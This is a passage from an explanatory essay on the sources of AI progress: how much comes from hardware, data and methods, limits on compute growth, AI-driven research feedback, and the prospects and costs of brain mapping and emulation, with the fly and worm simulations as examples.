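| Ho and colleagues, highest | 50× | 29% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 28% |

Ho's best guess in 2026, including post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He added that his answer might change from day to day. About half is therefore a reasonable guess for hardware's share, but the measurements do not rule out 30% or 70%.

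### How much of the efficiency came from data

If training efficiency had improved 10× a year, it would have increased about a millionfold in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Ho found this hard to believe because the two networks have fairly similar designs. He suggested that most of the improvement came from better data.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that some of the apparent gain in efficiency may come from training models on what the tests measure. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3, a later Chinese model, was also trained on vast quantities of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that suited the standard tests. Millidge thought that Llama 2 would probably do far better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts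 from 2008, but nobody measures that.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also make training look more efficient than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability while using 3% of its training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested data and model design separately. They trained small models with every combination of publicly available training recipes and data collections from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 used, switching from 2019 data to the best modern data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing. Improvements to the model and the training procedure helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

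With both improvements combined, Patel and Han measured an efficiency gain of only 1.57× a year, which would put the hardware share at 78%. They expected large models to behave differently, because a small network has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Their tests used easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, so the results might also differ for programming or mathematics.

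If Patel and Han's result holds for larger models, much of what the share calculation credits to better methods is not the kind of conceptual breakthrough McCarthy was waiting for. People improved the training data largely by finding out which web pages produced better models. In that case, the gains could also run out, because most of the collections Patel and Han studied are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can improve it only so much.

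### Why the split may have no single answer

The share calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training small transformers and comparing them with LSTMs, the main type of language network before transformers. They also removed improvements made since 2017, such as newer ways of representing each word's position in a sentence.

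Most of these improvements saved less than half the computing, and the saving did not seem to grow with scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, did grow with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

Extending these trends to the scale of 2023, about 10^22 operations, gave the following gains over an LSTM:

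- about 352× from the early transformer
- 3.7× from a better balance between model size and data, which DeepMind had introduced with Chinchilla
- 2.6× from all the other improvements they included

The product is about 3,400×, close to the 3,360× that Gundlach and colleagues report. The two gains that grow with scale make up 88% of its logarithm. With 10^16 operations, the total might be only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives over a decade.

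This makes the split depend on the baseline. Suppose engineers train larger transformers each year without improving the design, and increase the computing by 4.1× a year, as the builders of notable models have done. The transformers' efficiency would still appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but would not grow compared with an ordinary transformer. Under the share formula, with LSTMs as the baseline, better methods would account for ln 1.63/(ln 4.1 + ln 1.63), or 26% of the progress, although nobody had found a better method.

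The networks had at most 29 million weights, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend by a factor of more than 100,000. Better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also account for a gain 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho's team had estimated. Data and other changes they did not test may explain the difference.

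Even at a single scale, the gains do not multiply as the formula suggests, because the benefit of each improvement depends on which others are already in use. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they tested, the total gain was 7.9×, although the separate gains multiplied to 21.7×. In Patel and Han's experiment, separate gains of 12× and 3.7× would multiply to about 44×, but the best data and the best recipe together gave only about 15× over six years (1.57^6).

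The estimate also depends on the performance target. An earlier study of image recognition found that by 2019 people could match AlexNet with 44 times less computing than in 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objected that an easier target would make better methods look less important, because old networks could reach it with modest extra computing. With a hard enough target, better methods seem to explain almost all the progress, because an old network might never reach it.

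Computing also helps people find new methods. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that companies use most of their research computing for experiments and other work besides the final training runs. In a discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one commenter argued that most of the new algorithms would not exist if computing had never become cheaper, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error behind them. Moravec made the same argument in 1976.

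The transformer also supports his argument. On small machines its advantage over an LSTM would have looked modest, so researchers could easily have overlooked it. McCarthy's test of running a program overnight relied on the assumption that a good method's advantage would show on a slow computer given enough time. The test may work for a finished program, but it is less likely to work for a learning method whose advantage appears only after an enormous amount of training.

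New methods also make it possible to use more hardware. Patel and Han point out that many improvements to model design did little for efficiency but stopped large training runs from failing or running out of memory. The share calculation therefore describes how fast two quantities grew, but not how much progress there would have been if one of them had stood still.

### Where the additional computing came from

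Training compute can grow because companies use more chips, faster chips or longer training runs. For models since 2018, Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth to the number of chips and about a third to longer runs. That leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips. (Companies also seem to keep their chips busy for a larger part of the time, but only 22 models had usable data on this.)

If training compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute, and faster chips account for 27% of that share, then faster chips account for only about 16% of the total growth. The older hardware argument centred on Moore's law, but most of the recent growth in training compute came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

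Longer runs will probably be the first of these to stop contributing. Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 and estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a company would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. On this trend, the largest runs would reach nine months around 2027. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow about 3.6× a year (5/1.4) instead of 5×. Companies could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

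The number of chips cannot grow at its recent rate indefinitely either. If it accounts for 40% of a fivefold yearly increase, it grows by a factor of 5^0.4, or about 1.9, each year. In ten years, that would multiply it by 625. A company that now trains on $1 billion worth of chips would need $625 billion worth at today's prices. Its electricity use would grow by a similar factor unless chips became more efficient.

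The supply of AI hardware was still growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that total AI computing capacity had grown 2.6× in a year. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, had doubled between the second and third quarters. Epoch AI had reported in March that the combined speed at which AI chips can read and write their memory had been growing 4.1× a year. On this measure, memory was not falling behind processing, although speed does not measure the amount of memory that manufacturers can supply.

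But even this growth is too slow for the largest training runs to keep growing as they have. If runs stop getting longer and training compute still grows 5× a year, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing capacity must grow 1.9× a year (5/2.6). If the largest run used 1% of that capacity in one year, the largest run about seven years later would need all of it, leaving none for other companies or for running finished models.

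Growth in training compute has slowed before, around 2018. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tentatively suggests that training runs above roughly 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Companies later built bigger clusters, so a slowdown need not be permanent. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, another slowdown would also slow measured improvement in methods, because the most valuable methods yield their gains only as training gets larger.

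### AI systems as a source of better methods

If physical compute grows more slowly, AI systems might compensate by finding better methods themselves. Better methods would make those systems more capable, or let more of them run on the same chips, so they could improve the methods further. Some researchers expect this loop to produce a "software intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress without much new hardware.

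Whether progress would speed up or slow down depends on a number r, the returns to research. If people double all the research effort that has ever gone into AI methods, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and the amount they do each year is proportional to their efficiency. Each doubling of total effort requires twice as much new work as the previous one, but the researchers work 2^r times as fast. It therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long:

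- With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates.
- With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, and progress slows down.

Existing estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. According to Epoch AI, they typically assume that efficiency grows 3× a year. Using Ho's guess of 10× instead would roughly double r, since ln 10/ln 3 is about 2.1. But the estimates also attribute all efficiency gains to research. If half of those gains came from larger training runs, r would fall by half, almost cancelling the increase. Ho thought the need for more computing would probably prevent an explosion, but he gave about a 15% chance to efficiency growing 100,000-fold in one year.

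Data could be another limit. AI systems might need records of people doing millions of tasks in every kind of job, which would take years to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concluded that such shortages would slow AI progress but probably not stop it from accelerating. Patel and Han's results fit this view in one respect, since finding better training data often means trying many filters and testing the resulting models, and AI agents could automate much of that work.

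The direct evidence from AI companies is still weak. Neither OpenAI's success rates for its agents nor METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much AI has increased the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. A company can use AI for a large share of its research and still progress at the old rate if a shortage of chips delays its experiments.

Outsiders can instead look for an acceleration in the models' abilities. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data and usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But their method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

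On real data, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024. That was several months before the rise of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues think reasoning models probably explain why progress after September 2024 was slightly faster than the earlier trend predicted, since every model that set a record after October was a reasoning model. Both changes began long before AI agents could do much research on their own.

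## Mapping the brain as a source of the missing software

People who expected fast computers but had no program to run on them had one working example of intelligence, the brain. If they could copy the brain accurately enough, they might not have to invent the program. Nobody could do this yet because, as Claude Shannon remarked in 1963, nobody would know how to connect the circuit elements of an artificial brain.

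In longer extracts quoted by Muehlhauser, Shannon said in 1961 that people knew neither the brain's detailed circuitry nor how its individual components worked. A map of the connections would fill only the first gap. He also suspected that an efficient machine for recognising patterns would rely on groups of components acting together, so that nobody could say what any single transistor was for. Such a machine might be very hard to design, but he thought the hardware would probably be ready if people worked out the theory within a few years.

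In 1963 Shannon divided AI research into three approaches. The logical approach looked for procedures guaranteed to solve every problem of a given kind, the heuristic approach used rules of thumb, and the neurological approach simulated nerve cells. The largest simulated networks had a few thousand cells, and their builders had to guess how real cells worked and connected. Shannon expected nothing spectacular from this approach for ten or twenty years unless there was a breakthrough in the study of the nervous system. He was right to be cautious, since the first wiring diagram of a whole nervous system, that of a worm, appeared in 1986.

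### Emulating a brain, finding its learning rules or borrowing an idea

The most ambitious proposal is to copy an entire brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) drew up a roadmap for doing so after an Oxford workshop of experts on neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. It distinguished emulation from simulation, as does *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the field's progress since then. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must produce them by reproducing the original's internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail.

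Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. A true emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it had no such memory.

Emulation is appealing because it does not seem to need a theory of intelligence. The builders would have to know what each kind of neuron does with its inputs, but not why billions of neurons together can do algebra. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, this would turn much of the software problem from "insight" into "grind", which people can speed up with money and steady work.

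A less laborious proposal is to discover how the brain learns and let a machine learn in the same way. Bostrom argued for this in 1997 and later described copying a particular brain as an extreme version of the same approach. He thought that, besides fast hardware, a machine would need the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input. Cameras and microphones could provide the input. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules.

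One candidate was Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. In its simplest form, the change in the connection's strength is

Δw = η × x × y,

where x and y are the activities of the two neurons and η is a small constant. Everything in this formula is available at the synapse itself, so nobody has to supply a correct answer, as they do in backpropagation. Bostrom recognised that nobody had explained how this rule alone could produce every kind of human learning, and he expected the brain to use rewards as well.

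The initial structure worried him more, because if every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, researchers would have to work out each circuit separately. He found several reasons to doubt that abilities depend on such circuits. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is organised similarly across regions and species. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille.

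One exception is the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. People who lose it can no longer form new memories of facts and events, because no other region takes over. A large cortex is also not enough for human language, since whales have larger cortices than humans and lack it. Bostrom thought a fairly simple difference might explain this, since human ancestors pulled ahead of other apes too quickly for evolution to have added much specific design.

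Bostrom made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by 2012. A neural network called AlexNet transformed AI research that year, but it learned by backpropagation, which he had called biologically unrealistic. He was right that a general learning rule could achieve a great deal with enough data and computing power, but AI researchers did not need neuroscientists to discover it.

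Engineers can also borrow a single idea from the brain and build it into a program that otherwise works differently. Kurzweil gave the example of speech recognition software that used models of the brain's hearing regions. Sven Truckenbrodt proposes a broader version, in which maps of brain circuits would inspire computer designs that use much less energy and need less human help to learn. Borrowing does not require a complete map or theory of the brain, but nobody knows in advance which features are worth copying.

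Early evidence is mixed on whether copying a whole wiring pattern helps artificial networks. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an October 2026 preprint in which artificial networks wired like a fly's nervous system beat randomly rewired versions on two tasks. Another study found no consistent advantage on a different task.

### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the idea that understanding of the brain would keep pace with computers. In October 2011 they published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*, responding to Kurzweil's forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. In passages reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they argued that running existing software faster would not be enough. They said that better software would first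 require a scientific understanding of human cognition, and that researchers were "just scraping the surface" of it.

They mainly argued that this understanding becomes harder to acquire as research advances, an effect they called the "complexity brake". According to the extract in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation between neurons, which forces scientists to revise what they thought they knew. Other extracts, in *Existential risk from AI*, describe scientific progress as slow laboratory work with occasional flashes of insight that nobody can schedule. Their examples include the discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after repeated use.

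Allen and Greaves did not think better scans would solve the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the simulation also requires knowing how the parts work together. This is the second of Shannon's two gaps, and it applies to brain emulation as much as to any theory of thinking.

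They accepted that the complexity must have a limit, since the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys the laws of physics. They therefore agreed with Kurzweil that strong AI was possible, but disagreed about when it would arrive.

### Kurzweil's answer from the genome

Kurzweil replied the following week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen did not seem to have read his book. He attributed to Allen the claim that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. His strongest argument was that this is impossible because the genome contains far too little information to describe them all.

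A short calculation supports him. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits. A list of where each of the brain's 10^14 connections leads would therefore need

10^14 × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

or about 460 trillion bytes. Kurzweil again put the design information in the genome at tens of millions of bytes, roughly ten million times less. Genes cannot specify the connections one by one, so they must specify patterns that the growing brain repeats. Kurzweil thought the cortex contained about a billion such repeated units for recognising patterns. Experience adds a great deal more information, but he pointed out that AI systems can learn from experience too.

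This limits how long the design can be, but a short design can still be hard to discover. An embryo's cells turn the genome into a brain through a long process of growth that nobody can reproduce on a computer. The program that trains a language model is also short, yet people struggle to explain the weights it produces. The calculation also suggests that learning rules would be hard to find in a map of an adult brain, because nearly all the information in the map would be the result of growth and learning, and researchers would have to work back from it to the rules.

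Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to copy a whole brain without understanding it. As in his answer to Lanier, he planned to learn the brain's methods and use them to guide AI. The bird comparison is therefore a better objection to emulating a brain from scans alone than to his plan.

Kurzweil based his forecast on a "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which information technology improves exponentially. When Allen and Greaves objected that this was not a physical law, he replied that physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He thought unpredictable technology projects similarly add up to a smooth trend. This argument works for the price of computing, which people can measure every year, but understanding of the brain has no comparable unit. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* concluded that Allen's essay did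 not contain enough evidence to settle the matter, and that settling it would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI.

Allen and Greaves's premise that better software requires a scientific understanding of cognition has weakened since 2011. They considered the possibility of building something equivalent to a brain from scratch, but thought AI research was far from achieving it. Companies have since trained models that solve research-level mathematics problems without such an understanding of cognition. Those models still lack human-level general ability, so the missing abilities may still require the understanding Allen and Greaves had in mind.

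### How researchers make a connectome

Mapping the brain's wiring, unlike understanding it, is a task whose progress people can measure. Researchers make a connectome in five steps:

1. **Fixing.** They treat the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, then remove it. The process destroys the brain, so they can only map a dead animal.
2. **Slicing or expanding.** They cut the tissue into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick, or make it swell so that small details become larger. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)
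3. **Imaging.** They photograph the tissue with a microscope, usually an electron microscope.
4. **Tracing.** A program aligns the images and follows each neuron from one to the next.
5. **Proofreading.** People look for the program's mistakes and correct them.

The images must be extremely detailed because nerve fibres can be very thin. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the necessary resolution at a few tens of nanometres. If researchers divided the tissue into cubes 10 nanometres wide and stored one byte for each, a cubic millimetre would take up (10^5)^3 = 10^15 bytes, which is a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres and would fill about 500 petabytes.

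Expansion lets researchers use light microscopes, which are simpler but normally cannot separate points closer than about 250 nanometres. They soak the tissue in a polymer that swells and pulls everything apart evenly. If the tissue becomes 20 times as wide, 250 nanometres in the swollen tissue corresponds to 12.5 nanometres in the original. Researchers can also attach coloured labels to particular molecules, whereas electron microscopes show little about which molecules are present. But the swollen tissue takes up 20^3, or 8,000, times as much space, so there is far more to photograph. X-ray microscopes can image thicker sections, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe the method as still emerging.

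Tracing is difficult because errors accumulate along a neuron. A fibre that runs straight through a millimetre of tissue cut into 30-nanometre sections crosses about 33,000 of them. Even if a program followed it correctly from one section to the next 99.99% of the time, the chance of tracing it without an error would be 0.9999^33,000, or about 4%. Losing a fibre splits one neuron into two fragments, while jumping to a neighbouring fibre joins two separate neurons and adds connections that do not exist.

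### From the worm to the fly

The first connectome was that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. It has only 302 neurons, but mapping them took more than ten years in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Computers of the time were of little use for analysing the pictures, so people traced the neurons by hand.

By 2024 researchers had mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Programs did most of the tracing, but they made many mistakes. According to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, 287 researchers from more than 76 laboratories, helped by volunteers, spent an estimated 33 person-years on proofreading. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron.

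A larger map followed in 2026, covering the whole central nervous system of an adult male fruit fly, including the nerve cord, which is similar in function to the human spinal cord. The project's members, including researchers at the Janelia research campus in Virginia, Google and the University of Cambridge, released the finished data in June and published their paper in *Cell* in September. Popular AI reports that they found 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. The full list of connections takes up 1.1 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

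| Nervous system | Neurons | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---:|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 302 | All of it, by 1986 |
| Adult fruit fly, brain | About 140,000 | All of it, by 2024 |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | About 166,700 | All of it, by 2026 |
| Mouse, brain | About 70 million | Small parts |
| Human, brain | About 86 billion | Small parts, including a cubic millimetre in 2021 |

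Researchers have also mapped the brain of a fruit fly larva and the nervous system of a marine worm larva. By September 2025 they had imaged and traced several whole brains of zebrafish larvae and were proofreading the results.

In neuron count, the step from fly to mouse is about as large as the step from worm to fly. The fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, and the mouse's has 500 times as many as the fly's. The fly connectome came 38 years after the worm's. If the next step took as long, a mouse connectome would be finished in the early 2060s, but two maps are too few to establish a trend.

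### The cost of a mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent projects on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron has therefore fallen by a factor of 165 in roughly 40 years, halving about every five and a half years. This is much slower than the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported for the computing power a dollar buys.

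At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost

$100 × 70 million = $7 billion.

This is probably too low for the methods used on zebrafish, because mouse neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. In 2023 the British medical charity Wellcome estimated that proofreading alone could take about 100,000 person-years for a mouse connectome. That is nearly three hours per neuron, six times as long as for the fly.

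Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the rest of the charity's calculation. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Finding the workers would also be hard. Zanichelli and colleagues think that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including related fields. If all 5,000 did nothing but proofread, they would need 20 years.

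Truckenbrodt's estimate is higher still, at 30 hours of work and £1,000 per neuron, or £70 billion for a mouse. These figures vary so much partly because neurons differ greatly in size, and a price measured on one animal may not apply to another.

### The claim of $100 million and five years

In contrast, *Building Brains on a Computer* claims that recent advances have made it feasible to map a full mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. That is about $1.43 per neuron, a seventieth of the cost per neuron for zebrafish. At the historical rate of improvement, costs would take more than 30 years to fall that far, so the claim depends on costs falling much faster than they have in the past.

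The proposal for mapping the brain rests on three advances. Expanding brain tissue by a factor of 20 would allow light microscopes to replace electron microscopes. Protein barcodes, developed by the non-profit E11 Bio, would give each neuron its own mixture of proteins, which coloured antibodies make visible. Google's PATHFINDER program would do much of the neuron tracing and checking.

Barcodes help a program reconnect broken fibres. If the program loses track of a neuron and later finds a fragment with the same mixture of proteins, the two pieces probably belong together. With k proteins, each either present or absent, there are 2^k possible mixtures. Twenty proteins would give about a million, so roughly 70 of a mouse's neurons would share each one. That may not matter much, because the program only has to distinguish neurons that pass close enough to be confused. But the barcodes must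 reach nearly every neuron and remain readable along its whole length.

The claim also assumes that people will do almost none of the proofreading. PATHFINDER is said to allow the checking of about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. (A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre.) A mouse brain contains about 5 × 10^11 cubic microns, so checking it would take

5 × 10^11 / 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours.

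If the program can work unattended, 170 copies could finish in five years. If each of those hours needs a person, the job would take about 3,700 working years. The charity's figures imply $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, so the proofreading would cost between $260 million and $780 million, well over the entire budget.

Cheap proofreading alone would not bring the cost down to the claimed total. Adapting the charity's estimates, E11 Bio (2024) allowed $300 million for imaging with electron microscopes and $400 million a year for two years to align and trace the images. These steps come to $1.1 billion, eleven times the claimed total. E11 Bio, which has an interest in promoting its barcodes, says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the cost of a mouse connectome. But by its own figures, the share is about 86% if proofreading costs $7 billion and 95% if it costs $21 billion.

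The $100 million figure is still possible, because the new methods change every step at once. Expansion makes imaging simpler, and barcodes help with both tracing and proofreading. But the figure is a projection for a combination of methods that nobody had used to map a whole mouse brain when the essay appeared. Google Research is working more gradually, starting with a small part of the mouse brain. It compares this approach to the early years of the Human Genome Project, when scientists read a small portion of the genome while they improved their technology.

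### The distance to a human brain

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. At the most optimistic price per neuron for the mouse, it would cost about $120 billion, which a large government could afford. The images would take up to a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes, and Google Research considers gathering and analysing that much data beyond existing technology. In 2021 Google and researchers at Harvard mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, roughly a millionth of the whole.

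*Building Brains on a Computer* nevertheless predicts that a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades. Its author took up the subject hoping that brain emulation would make advanced AI safer, but became less sure of this because AI was developing so fast. That progress also speeds up mapping, since programs that learned from data now do most of the tracing. But mapping can supply the missing software for strong AI only if it produces a working brain emulation before researchers who train models find another way.

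## From a wiring diagram to a working model of a brain

A finished connectome lists a brain's neurons and counts the synapses between them, but a simulation also needs rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers have to measure those rules, guess them or find them by training, and their choice affects what they can conclude from the model.

### What a connectome leaves out

Researchers can write a connectome as a table in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that this table lacks the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal takes effect and the electrical properties of the neurons. Two neurons with identical connections can behave differently if one needs far more input to fire.

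Some signals don't pass through the synapses in the table. Neurons can exchange current through gap junctions, which are tiny channels between touching cells. The worm's connectome includes these, but the fly's does not. Neurons can also release neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the tissue and affect any cell with the right receptor. Hunger and arousal change how a circuit responds to the same taste.

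A connectome also shows the brain at a single moment. It doesn't show how synapses change, so a model built from the connectome alone cannot learn anything new.

These gaps probably matter more in some animals than in others. Mineault notes that the brain's wiring is much the same from one fly to the next, and that this wiring fills much of the role that learning has in a mammal's cortex. A fly keeps track of its direction, for example, with a physical ring of neurons in which the active spot moves as the fly turns. A model that works for a fly may therefore be only weak evidence that the same approach would work for a person.

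### A fly brain built from one equation

The simplest common model of a neuron that sends pulses, or spikes, is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

- V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and V_rest is its value when nothing is happening.
- I is the current flowing in from other neurons, and R is the membrane's resistance.
- τ sets how quickly the voltage responds.

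The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. The second term pushes the voltage away from it. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V returns to its resting value.

Suppose V_rest is −52 millivolts (mV), the threshold is −45 mV and τ is 20 milliseconds. A steady input with RI = 5 mV raises the voltage to −47 mV, so the neuron never fires. With RI = 10 mV, the voltage reaches the threshold after 20 × ln(10/3), or about 24 milliseconds. If the neuron then rests for 2.2 milliseconds, it fires about 38 times a second.

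In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) gave these values to every neuron in a model of the fruit fly's brain. They took the connections of about 127,000 neurons from the connectome. They decided whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets based on the transmitter it releases, which another program had predicted from the microscope images.

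In their version, a spike adds 0.275 mV to the receiving neuron's input for each synapse from the sender, or subtracts it if the sender is inhibitory. This input fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. A spike that arrives through 100 synapses adds 27.5 mV to the input, but the neuron's voltage responds slowly and rises by only about 4.3 mV before the input fades. That is short of the 7 mV needed to reach the threshold, though two such spikes arriving together would be enough. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275 mV figure. They took the other numbers from earlier studies and did not train the model.

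They tested the model on feeding. A fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a trunk-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

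They then tested the model against living flies, bred so that light would switch on one chosen type of neuron, and observed whether the proboscis moved. Of 106 types, the model predicted that 11 would move it, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 that it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types moved the proboscis, so always predicting no movement would have been right 87% of the time.

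Other tests were harder to pass by guessing. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not when the fly tasted strong sugar, and experiments on living flies confirmed both. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct, or 84% without the 106 types.

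The model's errors mostly came from what the map leaves out. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed a type of neuron that probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It was also wrong about a type that seems to depend on neuropeptides.

### Forty years with the worm's map

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, which makes it the easiest animal to simulate, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, published in 2011, reported that a major gap had remained in the map of the nerve cord. *Light, heat, action*, a 2015 review, argued that even a complete map could not explain the worm's behaviour, because experience and internal states change how well the connections work. OpenWorm, a public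 project to simulate the entire animal, was still unfinished in 2026.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the wiring predicts the flow of signals. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron in the head and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably to the first.

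They compared these measurements with a simulation based on the connectome. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly, but overall the simulation was less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair. Many directly connected neurons showed no reliable response to each other, and some neurons responded strongly to others with which they had almost no connection.

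The simulation might have failed only because its synapse strengths were wrong, so Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements without adding connections. The fit improved but was still poor. They also tested mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, and the signals in these worms matched the wiring somewhat better. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak connections, yet activating it excited three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared.

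This is strong evidence that the worm's wiring does not determine its activity, but the problem may be smaller in larger animals than this suggests. Neuropeptides spread by diffusion, which works well across a worm a millimetre long but may be slower or weaker in a large brain. The worms were also unusual, since the added genes made them sluggish and the experimenters had to hold them still.

Researchers have since built models that use such measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) compares its model's simulated responses with the map of Randi and colleagues, but only for a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement.

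### The fly that Eon Systems announced

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae and then eating. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) set out a much larger ambition, to make a copy of a person's brain that "should feel like you".

The company gave a more modest account two days later. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team had joined existing parts. The brain was the model by Shiu and colleagues, and Shiu was on the team. The body was NeuroMechFly, a published physical simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program passed information between the two:

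1. Virtual taste or dust activated the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculated which other neurons fired.
3. The program read a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, such as DNa01 and DNa02 for steering.
4. Separate controllers turned those commands into leg movements, which changed what the fly sensed.

The controllers had learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the lifelike steps were not evidence that the brain model was accurate. The brain model influenced only when the fly walked, turned, groomed or ate, and the team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affected the body. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports that a fly has about 1,300 neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon used a handful of them. It also connected a model of the fly's visual system, but described the resulting activity as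 "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

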